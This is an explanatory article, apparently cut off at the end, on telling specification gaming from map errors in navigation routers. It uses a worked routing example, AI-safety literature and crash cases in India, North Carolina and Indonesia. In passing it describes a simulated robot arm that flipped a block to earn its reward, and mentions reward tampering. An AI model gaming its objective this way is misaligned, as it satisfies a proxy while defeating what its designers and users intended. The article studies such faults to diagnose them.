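# Specification gaming or map error: diagnosing route planners that send cars down closed or unbuilt roads

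## How a route planner chooses a road, and two ways the choice goes wrong

A route planner, or router, is a program, found in car navigation units and phone map apps, that takes a starting point and a destination and returns a list of roads to drive. Now and then a router sends a car down an unusable road, such as a bridge with a missing span or a link road that was never finished. Investigators then have to ask whether the router satisfied an objective that its designers had stated badly, or optimized a sound objective using a wrong map. Writers on AI safety call the first failure specification gaming. The second is a world-model error, which is a false or missing belief about the world. A router's model of the world is its map, so in a router this is called a map error. Both failures can produce the same route, so the route alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

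### Roads as a graph

Route planners treat a road network as a graph, in which points represent junctions and links represent the road segments between them. Each segment has a weight, a number that is never negative, and a route's weight is the sum of its segments' weights. When the weights are driving times, the route with the lowest total is what *Efficient Fastest-Path Computations in Road Maps* (2018) calls the "fastest path".

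*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015), a survey of routing algorithms, uses a standard test graph of Western Europe with 18.0 million junctions and 42.5 million one-directional road segments. Every road belongs to one of 13 categories, and category *i* has an average speed of 10 × *i* kilometres per hour, so a one-kilometre segment in category 6 takes one minute. These times are calculated from length and category, without anyone driving the road, so an unbuilt bridge would get an equally precise time if someone had entered it in the map.

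Take a driver who wants to get from O to D and has three routes open to her, or apparently open:

| Route | Minutes in the stored map | The real road |
|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge | 12 | Closed: a span is missing |
| Along a street barred to through traffic | 15 | Drivable, but unlawful as a shortcut |
| By the ring road | 20 | Open |

The textbook way to find the cheapest route is Dijkstra's algorithm. It keeps a list of junctions, each with the best time found so far, and always works next on the junction with the lowest time. To follow it, split the routes up. The near bank of the river is 5 minutes from O, the bridge takes 2 minutes, and D is 5 minutes beyond the far bank. The barred street begins 6 minutes from O and takes 9 minutes more. The ring road begins 8 minutes from O and takes another 12. If the router counts only minutes, the search runs like this:

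1. From O, the near bank gets a time of 5, the entrance to the barred street 6, and the ring-road junction 8.
2. The near bank has the lowest time. Crossing the bridge from there gives the far bank 5 + 2 = 7.
3. The street entrance, at 6, comes next. D gets its first time, 6 + 9 = 15.
4. The far bank, at 7, comes next. It gives D a time of 7 + 5 = 12, which replaces the 15.
5. The ring-road junction, at 8, offers D at 20. The 12 stands.
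6. D now has the lowest time on the list, and the search stops.

The planner can stop there because no segment has a negative travel time, so a detour through a junction it hasn't finished processing couldn't bring the total below 12 minutes. These steps use only arithmetic on stored numbers, so the planner adds 2 minutes for the bridge whether or not the bridge is still standing.

The search itself is rarely to blame for a bad route. Bast and colleagues report that all current state-of-the-art methods find provably exact solutions and differ in speed and memory. On the European network, a plain run of Dijkstra's algorithm takes about 2.2 seconds on average and scans some 9.3 million junctions, while a method that prepares shortcuts in advance scans 280 and finishes in about a tenth of a millisecond. Working products can be less exact. Valhalla, an open-source routing service, prunes its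 search for speed by default, and its developers provide a switch that turns the pruning off for the edge cases in which it misses the best route. A fault of that kind produces a route somewhat worse than the best one on the map, but it cannot add a bridge that the map lacks.

### The map, the cost function, the objective and the intention

That leaves the numbers, and what people meant by them. Four things are easy to run together here.

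The *stored map* is the router's record of road segments and junctions, their speeds and attributes, and any closures. A closure here means any state in which a car cannot or may not use a segment, whether the road is blocked, collapsed, unbuilt or barred to that vehicle. Ordnance Survey's *AccessValue*, a code list from Britain's national mapping agency, has the value "no" for cases such as a fully closed road and "destination" for a street open to local traffic only, which British signs mark "except for access". OpenStreetMap, a map database maintained by volunteers, has an equivalent label for local-traffic streets, and OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:motor vehicle=destination* matches it to signs such as Canada's "No through traffic". A separate label covers roads under construction, including new ones. Under the OpenStreetMap Wiki's guidance, mappers should apply it once work has started on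 the ground, not when the paperwork is signed.

The *cost function* is the code that turns a segment's stored attributes into the number that the search adds up. That number need not be a travel time. Valhalla adds "costs" to both the path cost and the estimated travel time, but adds "penalties" only to the path cost. By default, a gate with no access information adds 30 seconds to the driver's estimated time and 330 seconds to the path cost, which includes a 300-second penalty. Valhalla also has a penalty for entering streets that are open only to people with a destination there. If that penalty is set to 400 seconds, the barred street in the example has a path cost of 900 + 400 = 1,300 seconds, although the driver's estimate is still 15 minutes. The ring road, at 1,200 seconds, would then have the lower path cost.

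The *stated objective* is a description in words of what the router is meant to minimise, which here is the number of minutes until the car arrives. The code may minimise something different. Valhalla's developers note that its standard car setting gives a short travel time but not necessarily the shortest, because it also discourages turns and changes of road name. A single option makes the router minimise distance instead, so the route may change even though the map is the same.

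The *intended outcome* is what the designer and the driver want, including the parts nobody wrote down. They want the car to arrive soon, the trip to be lawful, and the driver to survive.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw similar distinctions for machine learning. Their "ideal specification" is the hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, the "design specification" is the proxy that the designer builds into the system, and the "revealed specification" is what the system does in use. For a router, the ideal specification corresponds to the intended outcome and the revealed specification to the route it produces. The design specification covers both the stated objective and the cost function, which are worth separating for a router because a programmer can write bad code for a good objective. Their scheme has no separate level for the map,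 but they note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if it fails in some way unrelated to specification, and a wrong map is one such way.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard definition of the term: "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Behaviour must meet both parts of this definition to count as specification gaming.

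Their leading example is a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without putting anything on the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm, though they also use "task specification" in a broader sense that includes the training environment.

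The same thing can happen on the way from O to D. Suppose that the stored map is correct. It shows the bridge as closed, so the search finds no way across, and it marks the street as barred to through traffic. But the designers defined cost as minutes and nothing else. The marking on the street doesn't affect the total, and 15 is less than 20, so the router sends the driver down the barred street. She reaches D in 15 minutes, as the router estimated. The trip fully satisfies the stated objective, because no route that a car can physically drive would have been quicker, but it doesn't achieve the intended outcome, because it was unlawful.

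Specification gaming requires only an objective with a loophole and a process good enough to find it. It does not require cunning, despite the word "gaming", or learning, although most of the cases in the DeepMind post involve systems that learn by trial and error. The route planner here has neither, but its exact search will find the barred street whenever the route through it scores best. Krakovna and colleagues note that, in general, a weaker algorithm may miss the loophole and so produce a result closer to what the designer wanted.

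A milder version of this happens on real streets. In *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, Lorente Martínez discusses rat-running, the use of narrow and mostly residential streets to avoid a congested main road. He cites an experiment by Aya Kojima and colleagues, who found that some navigation systems encourage it. He blames the router's goal, which is to find the best route for one driver while treating all other traffic only as part of that driver's surroundings. A router can therefore cause problems even when its map is accurate. Whether this counts as specification gaming is less clear. Most rat-running is legal, and both a driver in a hurry and the company that sells her the app may want exactly that route. Residents object, but people disagree about whether the intended outcome includes their wishes. Lorente Martínez thinks it should, and proposes that routers weigh the driver's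 gain against the harm to traffic in general. The example above uses a street that the law closes to through traffic because that case leaves much less room for argument.

### Map error

Now suppose the stored map is wrong about the bridge. The bridge collapsed last night, but the map still lists it as open, with a crossing time of 2 minutes. The search returns the bridge route at 12 minutes, and the driver follows it to the edge of the gap. This can happen even if the designers were careful and put a heavy penalty on the barred street. The request for the fewest minutes until arrival was sensible, but the record of the bridge was wrong.

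A router's stored map is a simple case of a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from separate parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model must be able to predict what would happen as a result of a given output. For a router, this roughly means predicting when the car will arrive if it follows certain road segments in a certain order. A world-model error in a router is a difference between the stored map and the real road. The map may contain something false, such as a bridge marked open that has collapsed, or lack something true, such as a weight limit that no surveyor entered.

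Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on its purpose. A misspelt street name, for example, does not affect the estimated arrival time. But a guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a proof that a route is optimal is a proof about the stored map, and it can hold even for the route over the missing span. Dalrymple and colleagues also show that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each road segment counts as a step and 99.9 per cent of the map's segments are correct, a route of 100 segments has only about a 90 per cent chance of being right throughout. This assumes that errors are independent and that the planner is no more likely to choose a wrong segment than a correct one.

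An error of this kind occurred in GraphHopper, another routing engine. A user asked on its forum, *Is it expected to route over under-construction roads?*, after the router sent them straight along a north–south road that did not exist. The map data marked the road as under construction, but with an unusual combination of labels that GraphHopper did not support, so the router treated it as an ordinary road. According to the reply, mappers had used the supported label 285,714 times and the unusual one 938 times. The user agreed that the common label made more sense and said they would correct the data. The "stored map" therefore means the router's own record of the roads, whatever the source data contains.

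A route over a closed or unbuilt road is not proof of a map error. Valhalla accepts requests that ignore live-traffic closures. It can also ignore construction labels if the operator has included roads under construction in its graph, and its developers recommend this for planning future routes. A router with such a setting left on could send a car down a closed road even though its map marked the closure correctly.

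The diagnosis matters because a map error is fixed by correcting the map, and specification gaming by correcting the objective. If the real trouble is the bridge record, penalizing the barred street leaves the bridge route at 12 minutes, and the planner keeps sending drivers to the gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also sorts risks by which countermeasures help, though it deals with far more capable systems. It separates "misalignment", in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from "mistakes", in which the system does not know that harm will follow. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. A planner that sends cars to a fallen bridge because its map still shows the bridge makes nearly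 the same kind of mistake. The paper adds that many real cases will be mixtures, and a route planner can also have both faults at once, with a fallen bridge on its map and no penalty for the barred street in its code.

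## Reconstructing what the router knew and what the road was like

To tell the two faults apart, an investigator has to find out what happened on one particular trip. Seven facts are worth collecting before anyone argues about objectives:

| Fact | What it helps to decide | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The route offered | Whether the router chose the closed road at all | The company's logs, screenshots, the phone's trip history, surviving passengers |
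| The stored map at that hour | Whether the router's own record included the closure | Dated copies of the map, the provider's history of edits |
| The true state of the road | Whether that record was wrong | Site inspections, photographs, satellite images |
| When the road changed | How long the record had been wrong | Flood and roadworks records, dated images, residents |
| Who knew of the change | Whether a correction was available | Users' reports and the replies to them, notices from the road authority |
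| Barriers and signs | Why the driver did not stop | Police photographs, the road agency's files |
| What the driver did | Whether the car was still on the route offered | The phone's location trace, cameras, witnesses |

The most useful evidence is the map the router was using at the time of the trip. If it listed a fallen bridge as open, the map was wrong. If it listed the bridge as closed and the router sent the car there anyway, the fault lies in the cost function or in a setting, such as Valhalla's option to ignore closures. If the router never gave a route over the bridge, neither explanation applies, and the investigator should look at the spoken directions, the road signs and the driver. A copy of the map from a week later is a poor substitute, because companies correct their maps after a crash.

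Records of what the router did are the hardest to get. Aircraft, trains and nuclear control rooms carry data recorders, and investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes relied on them. Lin (2021) points out in *Understanding and Mitigating New Risks in Location-Aware Technologies* that everyday navigation apps have nothing comparable, because the products are cheap and detailed recording raises privacy concerns. A company may keep its own logs, but outsiders see them only if the company releases them or a court demands them. Most public accounts of navigation-related car crashes come from police and reporters, who can inspect the road but not the router.

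### Three deaths at the Ramganga bridge

On 24 November 2024 three men on their way to a wedding died when they drove off a broken bridge over the Ramganga river, on the border between Bareilly and Budaun districts in Uttar Pradesh, India. The same day, a local police officer, Ashutosh Shivam, said that floods "earlier this year" had brought down the front portion of the bridge and that "this change had not been updated in the system", according to The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead*. He added that the approach had no safety barriers or warning signs.

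Shivam was describing a map error. The other evidence mostly supports him, though the evidence about the road is much better than the evidence about the router.

The bridge opened in April 2023, and a flood washed away its approach road later that year, according to Jagran's *3 मौतों के बाद भी 5 बार अटकी फाइल*, an October 2026 article in a Hindi daily. A senior official of the state's Public Works Department also said in Hindustan Times' *FIR against four PWD engineers in Budaun bridge case* that the bridge was in use until the flood. Many reports nevertheless called it unfinished or under construction. Because the bridge had carried traffic, it belonged on the map, so the likely error is a record that went out of date rather than a road that a mapper added before it was built.

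Sources disagree on the year of the flood. Shivam's "earlier this year" means 2024, and much of the early coverage repeated it. The police complaint, however, dates the collapse to the floods of 2023. Two days after the crash, the news agency AFP cited a local officer who gave the same year, in a report that The Standard ran as *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024). Pandey (2024), in *Google Maps removes route over damaged bridge after causing three deaths*, gives "September 2003", apparently a slip for 2023. The 2024 date has little support beyond the first day's police statement, so 2023 is more likely. If the app's map still listed the bridge as open, it had probably been wrong for more than a year.

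Accounts also differ on whether anyone had officially closed the bridge. Pandey reported that traffic stopped after the damage, while Jagran's October article blamed officials for never stopping it. Both can be true, since a missing approach road ends through traffic without an official order. An official order would have produced a notice for mapmakers to act on, but it is not clear that one existed.

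Google had other ways to find out. BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* describes how the app tracks traffic from users' phones, where a decrease suggests that fewer people are using a road, and takes reports from governments and users. Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee who founded his own mapping platform, told the BBC that Google prioritizes complaints about heavy traffic and those reported by authorities. A map operator then checks the change against satellite images, street photographs and government notices. He added that India has no system for officials to log road changes for apps to use. A broken bridge on a quiet rural road would rank low under those priorities. Local people knew about the damage and avoided the bridge, so they had no traffic jam to report, and the three men came from outside the area.

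The accounts of the barriers conflict less than they seem to. Shivam said there were none. According to the complaint, a thin wall had once blocked the way, but unidentified people had pulled it down, and an official in Budaun told Pandey much the same. The complaint also accuses the engineers of knowing the danger and deliberately leaving the road without barricades or reflectors. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* reported that after the crash the department built a new wall, put up barricades and posted closure signs. A proper barrier would probably have saved the three men, but it would not have changed a route computed from the stored map.

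Reports disagree about the trip itself:

- **The hour.** The Tribune put the crash at around 10 am on Sunday. heise online's *India* put it on Saturday evening in poor visibility, and Jagran's October article put it at night on the 24th.
- **The starting point.** The men set out from Noida according to the news agency PTI, in The Week's *PWD Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case* (2024), but from Gurugram according to ETV Bharat.
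- **The direction.** The Tribune had the car heading from Bareilly to Dataganj. PTI had it heading for a wedding in Faridpur, on the Bareilly side of the river.

The direction of travel PTI reported fits the damage. The flood washed away the approach on the Faridpur side, so a car could drive onto the bridge from Dataganj and fall off the far end, but could hardly have got onto it from the other bank. An investigator who wants to repeat the men's route request needs their starting point, their destination and the time.

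The evidence about the router is the thinnest. The families said the men were following Google Maps, and the complaint alleges that the app sent vehicles over the bridge and showed no obstacle. The police were more careful, saying in a statement carried by India TV's *Bareilly bridge tragedy* (2024) that GPS "might have directed them" across. Google then removed the road from its map. Pandey reported the removal on 27 November, and ETV Bharat dated it to four days after the crash. The removal shows that the road had been on the map until then, but not that the app had recommended it to these men.

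A test published the morning after the crash gives some evidence against a map error. For *3 Dead After Car Falls Off Incomplete Bridge In UP*, an article on a motoring website, Padmakumar (2024) asked Google Maps for a route between Navadia and Khallpur, two places near the bridge. The app's normal view showed the bridge in red with a row of dashes, which he thought some drivers might take for heavy traffic or a road block. If the app had shown that marking before the crash, Google's map may already have recorded the closure, and the cost function or the display would be more suspect. But Google could have edited the map overnight, and nothing shows that the men had asked for the route he tested. He also found an alternative with a similar arrival time, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-kilometre journey that villagers now make because the bridge is out, according to Jagran's *2 साल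 पहले Google Map के कारण गई थी 3 जानें*.

Map error remains the most likely diagnosis. The bridge had been impassable for about a year, the road was still on Google's map, and no one has offered evidence that the app had recorded the closure and ignored it. But none of these accounts includes the two records that could confirm the diagnosis, the route the app gave the men and the entry for the bridge that morning.

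### Google's part in the case

Early reports also disagreed about whether Google was a suspect. The day after the crash, police registered a first information report (FIR), which opens a criminal investigation in India. PTI first said that police had "booked" four engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official, but later in the same story said that the official was under investigation and not yet named in the FIR. ETV Bharat counted Google's regional manager among the accused. The Hindustan Times report is the best guide because it quoted the complaint, which names four engineers and one unidentified person and proposes that a case "may be filed" against the app's regional manager. Police also questioned a Google official. A Google spokesperson offered sympathy to the families and said that the company was helping the authorities, but did not describe what its map had contained.

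The case has since narrowed to one engineer. In March 2026 Punjab Kesari's *Google Map ने दिखाया मौत का रास्ता* (2026) reported that police had cleared three of the four and were preparing to charge an assistant engineer. By November, Jagran's *याद है गूगल मैप वाला वो हादसा* was reporting that the state government had approved a charge sheet against a junior engineer, one of the three reported cleared in March. On 1 December 2026 Amar Ujala's *मुढ़ा पुख्ता पुल हादसे* (2026) confirmed that police had filed the charge sheet against the junior engineer alone. The trial will start once the court takes up the case. Amar Ujala notes that the FIR mentioned Google's regional manager but reports no charge against him.

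A trial of a road engineer may never produce the missing records, because the court can decide whether he neglected a duty to keep cars off the bridge without learning what the router's map contained. The police didn't need to learn this for their investigation either, which is one reason two years of official work have added so little to the technical diagnosis.

### Hickory: a closure that the company had heard about

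A lawsuit in the United States contains the kind of evidence that the Indian case lacks. Philip Paxson was driving home on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep went into Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina, and he drowned. Fortune (2023) reported that his family was suing Google for negligence, claiming that Google Maps had directed him over a collapsed bridge. NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* reports that the bridge had washed out in a flood in 2013 and that Paxson, who was new to the area, came to it on a dark and rainy night.

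The suit includes email records from another Hickory resident. According to Schoenbaum's article for the Associated Press, the resident used the map's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to tell Google that it was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. An email from Google that November, almost two years before Paxson died, confirmed that the company had received the resident's report and was reviewing the change. The suit claims that Google took no further action.

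If the claims are true, this was still a map error, because Google had a report of the collapse but the correction never reached the router's stored map. The emails are relevant to blame. Saima Khan, an Indian lawyer whom the BBC interviewed about the Ramganga deaths, thought a map company might be liable for negligence if someone could prove that it had left its data uncorrected after receiving accurate and timely information. An investigator should therefore check the router's stored map to identify the fault, and separately check what reports the company had received to see whether it could have fixed the fault sooner.

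Private ownership of the road may help explain why the error lasted nine years, since a private road may have no public authority responsible for sending a closure notice. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), from the family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, lists private owners of the road as defendants along with Google. The suit also alleges that no signs or barriers marked the missing bridge, according to Straight Arrow News' *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*.

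All of this comes from one side of a civil case. When the family sued, Google expressed sympathy and said that its goal was accurate routing and that it was reviewing the claim. No court had tested the allegations at that point, and it is unclear what has happened in the suit since.

### Gresik: a driver who may have left the route

A crash in Indonesia shows why the list includes the route offered and the driver's movements. At about 10 pm on 5 April 2025, a BMW drove off the end of an unfinished section of the Krian–Gresik toll road in East Java. The driver and his passenger survived.

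KatadataOTO's *BMW Plunges from Toll Road Due to Map* reports, citing an Instagram post, that Google Maps had directed the driver to the unfinished road. The news agency ANTARA also attributed the fall to following the app's directions. If these accounts are right, the likely cause is again a map error, with the road treated as open before it was, much like the GraphHopper case, in which an unsupported label hid the construction work.

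Newsflare's *Driver plunges 40ft off unfinished bridge while following Google Maps* gives nearly the opposite account. It says Google had mapped the new road and even rerouted the driver away from the unfinished part, but the changing directions confused him. Statements from the people involved are closer to this account. A police inspector told NZ Herald that the driver had been too focused on Google Maps and had slipped into the restricted area through a gap in the barriers. The driver denied that the crash was his fault and said he had been trying to follow the GPS on his phone, "but it was confusing".

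None of this proves that the app's map was right. Newsflare, which sells video clips, gave no source for its claim about the reroute, and the inspector was explaining how the car got past the barriers, not what the router had recommended. If Newsflare is right, the router had chosen a safe route and the driver failed to follow it, so the crash involved neither a map error nor specification gaming. But "he was following Google Maps" could describe a driver who obeyed the route or one who misread it. Comparing the phone's location trace with the list of roads that the app had sent it would show which he did.

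### How common are these crashes?

Three cases are too few to show how often maps are to blame. The most systematic evidence comes from *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017), a study of accidents and other serious mishaps involving navigation devices. The researchers checked with police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and with two American transport safety agencies, but found no official database of such incidents. They used newspaper reports instead, as public health researchers do for rare events.

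They searched a news database for English-language stories published from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicate stories, they were left with 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by type, seriousness, technological cause and several other features. To check that they applied the categories consistently, both classified the same 40 articles. Their agreement on technological cause, corrected for chance, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. They divided the remaining articles between them and left the cause blank when a story gave too little information.

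The blanks matter, because they cover 38 of the 158 incidents. The other 120 break down like this:

| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect attributes of a road | 64 |
| – physical characteristics, such as surface or width | 30 |
| – clearance height | 17 |
| – traffic rules | 5 |
| – temporary blockage | 3 |
| – ferry line treated as a road | 3 |
| – bridge limits, private areas and national borders | 2 each |
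| Wrong or opaque route preference | 18 |
| Poor instructions or display | 18 |
| Wrong destination chosen from similar names | 8 |
| Place name matched to the wrong location | 7 |
| Missing or incorrect roads and other objects | 5 |

Closed and missing roads are rare among the 120 incidents. A collapsed bridge like the one over the Ramganga might count as a temporary blockage, a bridge limit or an incorrect object, depending on the coder, and these three categories together contain only 10 incidents. Cars stuck on dirt roads and lorries wedged under low bridges are far more common.

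The 18 route-preference cases come close to being faults in the objective. One involved a couple in Nevada who chose the "shortest path" option. The 64 attribute cases, however, include both map errors and faults in the cost function. When a lorry hits a low bridge, the map is at fault if it had no height for the bridge, but the cost function is at fault if the map had the height and the router never compared it with the lorry's. Lin and colleagues put both kinds of failure under the same heading, which covers data that providers had failed to collect as well as routing algorithms that did not account for road surfaces and the heights of overpasses. They recommend better data, but they add that routers must also use it intelligently, and that many of the incidents would not have happened if routers had taken account of the vehicle.

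How we read the 64 cases determines which kind of fault is more common. If the map lacked the relevant fact in all of them, adding the 5 missing or incorrect objects gives 69 map errors and 18 faults of preference, meaning faults in what the router was built to minimise. If the map had the fact in all 64 cases and the router ignored it, there are 5 map errors and 82 faults of preference. The true split is probably between these extremes, but the published table doesn't show where. The coders could not have found out, because they were working from news stories, and a reporter at the scene of a crash cannot see what the router's database contained.

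The sample has other limits, most of which Lin and colleagues point out. Newspapers prefer to report fatal accidents, so the share of deaths is probably too high. But if a driver died alone and left no sign of having used a navigation device, no story would have mentioned one. About 97 per cent of the articles came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, so the figures are a weak guide to roads in Uttar Pradesh or East Java. The figures are also old, since the articles date from 2010 to about 2016. Lin's 2021 dissertation still used the same 158 incidents.

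### Incident registers

Public registers of AI incidents are more current and include navigation apps. They help with finding cases but do not establish causes. In June 2026 a family of five in Hapur, Uttar Pradesh, waited two hours for rescue after their car fell into a deep drain. An online monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists the case as *Family Trapped After Google Maps Error Leads Car Into Drain in Hapur*. The entry attributes the harm to a "malfunction or error in routing" on the grounds that Google Maps uses AI, the family relied on it, and the car ended up in the drain. It gives no information about the app's map, the state of the road or the route offered. An AI system wrote both the summary and the reasoning, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

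An entry from the following month has the same weakness. OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026) concerns a family from Bhopal whose car left the road near Etawah in heavy rain and darkness. Those conditions can cause such a crash without a routing error, but the entry concludes that the use of the app "directly led to harm". The monitor's criterion is whether an AI system was involved in harm, and a crash can meet it whether the map was wrong, the objective was badly stated or the driver missed a turn.

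The AI Incident Database, another public register, uses more cautious wording for the Ramganga deaths, with a title saying that a navigation app "allegedly" directed the car over the bridge. But the report reproduced in its *Bareilly bridge accident* (2024) is the BBC's article, so an investigator who consulted both would have only one piece of evidence.

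## Scoring the route by its stated objective on the real road

An investigator who has the route, the stored map and the true state of the roads can tell specification gaming from map error in many cases with one short calculation. Let J(r, m) be the value of the stated objective for route *r*, calculated from map *m*. In the example of the trip from O to D, J is the number of minutes until the car arrives, so lower is better. Replacing the map with the true state of the roads, *w*, gives the real-road score J(r, w), which is the number of minutes the trip really takes, or infinity if the car never arrives.

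The router has no access to *w*. It returns the route *c* with the lowest score on the stored map. If *b* is the route with the lowest real-road score, the choice of *c* cost the driver

J(c, w) − J(b, w)

minutes. Call this the shortfall. A large shortfall means that the router did badly by its own stated objective when a better route existed, which points to a map error. If the shortfall is zero and people still object to the route, they are objecting to the objective, and that is where the fault lies.

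Comparing the chosen route with the best real route distinguishes a bad choice from a bad time estimate. Suppose that snow adds 10 minutes to every route and the map doesn't record it. A driver who expected a 20-minute trip arrives after 30 minutes, so the map and the estimate were both wrong. But no other route would have been quicker, so the planner still made the right choice and the shortfall is zero.

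Small errors in the map can also do only limited damage. If the map's time for every route is within ε minutes of the truth, then

J(c, w) ≤ J(c, m) + ε ≤ J(b, m) + ε ≤ J(b, w) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the map's errors, and the middle step holds because *c* scored at least as well as *b* on the map. If the map is accurate to within 3 minutes, *c* can therefore take at most 6 minutes longer than *b* on the real road. This guarantee doesn't cover a missing closure, because the map's error is infinite when it gives a time of 12 minutes for a drive that never arrives.

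### Four versions of the trip from O to D

The trip can go wrong in at least four ways. In each version below, the only stated objective is to arrive in the fewest minutes. The bridge takes 12 minutes when it is open, the barred street 15 and the ring road 20.

| What went wrong | Score of the chosen route on the stored map | Real-road score | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map lacks the bridge closure | 12 | Never arrives | Stored map |
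| The objective ignores the street ban | 15 | 15 | Stated objective |
| The map has the closure, but the code charges only 2 extra minutes for it | 14 | Never arrives | Cost function |
| The bridge closes after the driver sets off | 12 | Never arrives | Usually neither |

When the map lacks the closure, the calculation gives the right answer. The router picks the bridge, the real-road score is infinite, and two other routes would have got the driver to D. Because the objective counts only minutes, the barred street scores better than the other route. A router with a corrected map would have sent her down it, so an investigator who stops at the map error will miss a second fault, in the objective.

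When the objective omits the street ban, the shortfall is zero. The router forecast 15 minutes, the trip took 15 minutes, and no drivable route was faster. A better map wouldn't help, because the map already includes the ban.

A route can have an infinite real-road score even when the map is correct. Suppose a programmer treats a closure as a delay, like a gate that the driver has to stop and open. The map correctly marks the bridge as closed, but the code only adds 2 minutes to the usual 12, and the 14-minute total still beats the 15-minute alternative. The driver ends up at a bridge she can't cross, just as she would with a map error. A large shortfall therefore shows only that something failed between the stated objective and the route. The map is the likely cause, but the cost function, a setting or an inexact search could also be responsible, so the investigator still has to look up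 the bridge's entry in the stored map.

When a road closes after departure, the route's score depends on whether it is judged by the roads at departure or the roads the driver meets. Suppose a flood destroys the bridge three minutes after the driver leaves O, when she is still two minutes from the near bank. Her route was the best available when she set off but the worst on the roads she met. A map that was perfect at the moment of her request would have produced the same route, so it makes little sense to blame the map or the objective for that choice. A scheduled demolition would be different, because a notice would have existed and a good map would have included it. Many routers also recalculate during the trip. If this one did so after the bridge fell and still chose the bridge, the investigator should score that second request separately, against the map and the roads at that minute.

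### Which specification?

Whether the two-minute charge counts as specification gaming depends on what "specification" means in the definition by Krakovna and colleagues. If it means the stated objective, fewest minutes until arrival, the bridge route doesn't satisfy it, and this isn't gaming. If it means the code, the route does satisfy it, because its total of 14 was the lowest available, and this is gaming. It can't mean the intention, because no behaviour could satisfy the intention and also fail to achieve it.

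Rudner and Toner's three levels, which the first section matched to a router, have no separate place for code. A finer scale comes from Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people, or machines, aim at it. Krakovna and Kumar start from the ideal, design and revealed specifications and add two more levels between them:

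| Level | What it is | In a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A perfect description of the designer's wishes | A quick, lawful and survivable trip |
| Model | The closest approximation within a chosen formalism | The best objective that a sum of segment costs can express |
| Design | The stated objective | Fewest minutes until the car arrives |
| Implementation | A specification that a computer can execute | The cost function and the search code |
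| Revealed | The objective that an observer recovers from behaviour | Whatever the chosen routes seem to favour |

"Model" here means a mathematical form, not a model of the world. The form can't express some preferences exactly. For example, a driver might accept one toll road per trip but not two, and no fixed penalty on each segment can represent that.

Krakovna and Kumar place specification gaming between the model and design levels, where the stated objective is a poor proxy for what the designer could have asked for. The barred street is such a case. They distinguish gaming from side effects, in which the intended solution scores as well as any other but the objective leaves out something that matters. If the barred street and the ring road both took 15 minutes, the lawful route would tie, and choosing the barred street would be a side effect. But the ring road takes 20 minutes, so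 the lawful route scores worse and choosing the barred street is gaming.

The two-minute charge belongs one step further down, between design and implementation. Krakovna and Kumar place tampering in that gap, where a system exploits flaws such as a bug that lets it overwrite its own reward. That label doesn't suit the router, which overwrites nothing and only adds up the wrong number. They say other levels are possible, such as one for pseudocode, so their scheme is best used to locate a fault, not as a complete list of faults.

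A reader of the DeepMind post on specification gaming asked why anyone would worry about further problems if designers had faithfully captured the human concept of the task. Krakovna replied in June 2020 that they would still need to implement the reward function on correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from tampering with that function. She suggested that capturing the concept happens at the design level and that the other two problems arise at the implementation level.

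Her answer explains how the two-minute charge can happen under a sensible objective. It also broadens the term "specification gaming". The 2019 scheme put gaming above the design level, whereas the DeepMind post treats all three problems as challenges in solving specification gaming. Under the broader usage, the two-minute charge can reasonably be called specification gaming. An investigator can avoid the dispute by writing "the route satisfied the cost function but not the stated objective", which also shows the programmer where to look.

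### If the specification is "minimise cost on the stored map"

A router's designers assume that the stored map matches the road. If a specification needs "correct assumptions about the environment", then a bridge closure missing from the map is a fault in the specification.

The route over the missing span is easiest to classify as specification gaming if we describe the router's task as minimising cost on the stored map. An exact search always finds a lowest-cost route on that map, whatever the map contains. The route therefore satisfies the description, but the driver doesn't reach D, so the route fits both halves of the definition. By the same argument, every map error that leads to a bad route counts as gaming, whether the error is a nonexistent road, a wrong speed limit or a bridge that fell ten years ago.

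This reading has some merit. It accurately describes the program, which can consult only its map. It is also the right standard for some purposes, such as comparing which of two search algorithms finds the lowest total sooner on the same road graph. Whether a bridge in the graph has since collapsed is irrelevant to that comparison. Krakovna and Kumar also say that the implementation specification includes "agent and environment code", which might seem to cover a database of roads.

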